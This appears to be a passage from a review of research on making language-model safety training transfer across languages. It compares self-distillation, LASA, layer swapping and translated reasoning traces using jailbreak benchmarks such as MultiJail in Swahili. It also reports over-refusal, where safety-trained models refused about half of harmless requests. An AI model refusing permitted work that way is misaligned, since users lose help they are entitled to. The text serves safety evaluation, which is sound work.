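Qin and colleagues used a method that requires translated requests but no example responses. They trained four small open models on XSafety requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested them on MultiJail. In Llama-3-8B, the failure rate in Swahili, which was not in the training data, fell from 69.5% to 4.1%. Ordinary DPO on the same four languages only reduced it to 53.3%.

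The results for Qwen3-8B in Swahili look much worse, but they need careful reading:

| Qwen3-8B, Swahili | Failure rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 94.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.2 |
| DPO | 94.9 |
| Self-distillation, best version | 63.8 |

A reply counts as a failure here if it is unsafe or invalid (garbled or irrelevant), so the 95% failure rates do not measure unsafe answers alone. After self-distillation, 57.1% of replies were invalid and 6.7% were unsafe. The paper does not give this breakdown for the original model or the ordinary training methods, so the reduction in unsafe answers is unknown. It could be large, since the original Qwen3-8B gave unsafe responses to 63% of the Swahili requests in the ACTR researchers' tests.

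One example in the paper suggests that the original model often failed to understand requests. The user asks in Swahili how much to charge for sex with their 18-year-old daughter. Both the original model and the DPO-trained version take this as a question about the cost of a wedding. Qin and colleagues label this reasoning unsafe, but it looks more like a misunderstanding. The self-distilled model recognises the harm in its English reasoning, but then writes unrelated text in Swahili instead of a refusal.

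Self-distillation did little damage to general ability. Llama-3-8B scored 48.2% on a multilingual knowledge test both before and after training with the version of self-distillation that uses the student's own replies. DPO lowered the score to 41.5%, and supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 17.7%. That is below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. The same fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's score by only about 5 points. Some of the damage from multilingual safety training therefore depends on the model and the method, and can be avoided.

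Self-distillation avoids the expense of generating training responses with GPT-4o, which Qin and colleagues estimate at $650 for supervised fine-tuning and $1,200 for DPO in their experiments. But it needs more computing. One pass through the training data for Llama-3-8B took 2.1 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with 1.05 hours for supervised fine-tuning and 1.35 for DPO.

### Training at a layer organised by meaning

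Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, start from the observation that a model's middle layers represent a text's meaning more than its language. They compute two silhouette scores for each layer. The first is high when translations of the same request lie close together, and the second when requests in the same language do. They choose the layer where the first score exceeds the second by the most, which is layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B.

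They then train a small classifier on that layer's activity to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Finally, they fine-tune the model to write its responses with the classifier's output as an additional input. If the burglary question produces similar activity in that layer in English and Swahili, a classifier trained on English should also classify the Swahili version as harmful.

The training data cover English, Chinese and Korean. Qwen2.5-7B's rate of unsafe responses to MultiJail in Swahili fell from 56% to 13%, while training with six ordinary methods on the same languages left it between 44% and 57%. More unsafe responses remained on translated requests from HarmBench, another safety benchmark, where the Swahili rate fell from 86% to 25%.

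The classifier's effect depended on which layer it was attached to. When Yang and colleagues attached it to Llama's last layer, the average unsafe-response rate was 8.0%, compared with 2.8% at the chosen layer and 4.4% for the best ordinary method.

The method still depends on how well the model understands the language. Among Qwen2.5 models, the classifier identified harmful Swahili requests more accurately in those that did better on a Swahili knowledge test. This fits the view that safety carries over to a language only as far as the model understands it, so the method may offer little help in Twi or Bashkir. Average scores for general ability were slightly higher after training, in both English and other languages.

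Layer swapping would also use this internal structure, by combining layers from two copies of a model. Developers fine-tune one copy on English safety examples and the other on ordinary text in, say, Swahili. They then combine the middle layers of the first copy with the outer layers of the second, so they need no Swahili safety examples. But refusals may depend on the first copy's outer layers, which the swap removes. In Sarvam-30B, for example, the activity that accompanied refusals became large only in the last layers. A swapped model could then recognise a harmful Swahili request and still answer it.

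### Comparing the methods on one model

Three of the experiments report results for Qwen2.5-7B in Swahili:

| | Test | Swahili requests in training? | Original failure rate (%) | After DPO (%) | After the new method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency penalty | PKU-SafeRLHF | Yes | 93.9 | 92.8 | 7.2 |
| Self-distillation | MultiJail | No | 99.0 | 97.5 | 33.3 |
| LASA | MultiJail | No | 56.0 | 47.0 | 13.0 |

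In all three experiments, ordinary DPO in other languages barely improved safety in Swahili. Their agreement is stronger evidence than any one experiment, but all three used the same model, which writes Swahili poorly.

The results in the last column are not comparable enough to rank the methods. The consistency penalty had an advantage because its training data included Swahili requests. The self-distillation and LASA experiments used the same model and benchmark, yet their starting rates were 99% and 56%, perhaps because garbled replies were counted differently. The failure rate after self-distillation was 33.3%, of which 27.6 points were invalid replies and only 5.7 were unsafe ones.

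### Translating the reasoning in safety examples

Safety examples for reasoning models often include a reasoning trace as well as a refusal, so developers who translate the examples have to decide whether to translate the reasoning too. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"*, Al Sahili tested this during a five-week project in early 2026 for BlueDot, an organisation that runs AI safety courses.

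The model was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 whose developers had trained it to reason in the user's language. Al Sahili fine-tuned it on STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 safety examples, and tested it on two benchmarks in English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi. A Llama 3 model judged the responses.

| Average safety rate (%) | StrongREJECT | JBB |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 37.4 | 57.0 |
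| English examples | 66.0 | 75.4 |
| Translated requests, English reasoning | 80.5 | 83.2 |
| Translated requests and reasoning | 82.6 | 84.2 |

English examples alone produced more than half of the total improvement on both benchmarks. Translating the requests added 8 to 15 points. Translating the reasoning added only 1 or 2 more, which could easily be due to chance or the judge, so the experiment is weak evidence that translating the reasoning matters.

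Al Sahili also found that the model trained on translated reasoning often did better than the English-trained one, even in English. The extra variety may have helped it learn the safety rules rather than the wording of the examples. The results in Hindi were less consistent, possibly because of translation errors. The experiment used one very small model and tested only languages that were in the training data, so it mainly justifies running a larger one.

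### Over-refusal and larger models

Safety training can easily cause over-refusal. In the ACTR experiment, training randomly chosen neurons made the models refuse about half of the harmless requests in an English test.

The newer methods have not been put through a comparable test in the languages they are meant to help. The RefusEU researchers used only harmful requests to train their models and measure refusals. One possible reason for the models' lower correctness scores is that they had started to refuse harmless writing tasks. Bu and colleagues' three main test sets cover harmful requests and general knowledge. Qin and colleagues mention tests on harmless requests but do not report the results.

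Yang and colleagues considered only requests that are clearly harmful or clearly harmless. A locksmith's question about opening a locked door is neither, judging from its wording alone. A classifier that learned about burglary from English examples might give consistent but wrong results by treating that question as harmful in every language.

None of the experiments involved a frontier model. The largest model was the 70B Llama, and most of the others had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues found that their method worked about equally well in Qwen models from 7 to 32 billion parameters, with average unsafe-response rates around 4%. Frontier models understand low-resource languages better, so English safety training might carry over further in them without special methods. But in RefusEU, the larger model did worse than the smaller one in the low-resource languages after English-only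 training, so this can't be assumed.

The methods also assume that the model's English behaviour is the right standard for every other language. *MPO* (2025), an earlier method that teaches a model to prefer safe answers as strongly in other languages as in its dominant one, defends this assumption by arguing that safety guidelines are universal. That argument is reasonable for bomb-making or burglary, but less convincing for requests such as the one for banana jokes, which can be insulting in South-East Asia. Training a model to represent the English and Malay versions of that request identically could remove the distinction it needs to answer them differently.
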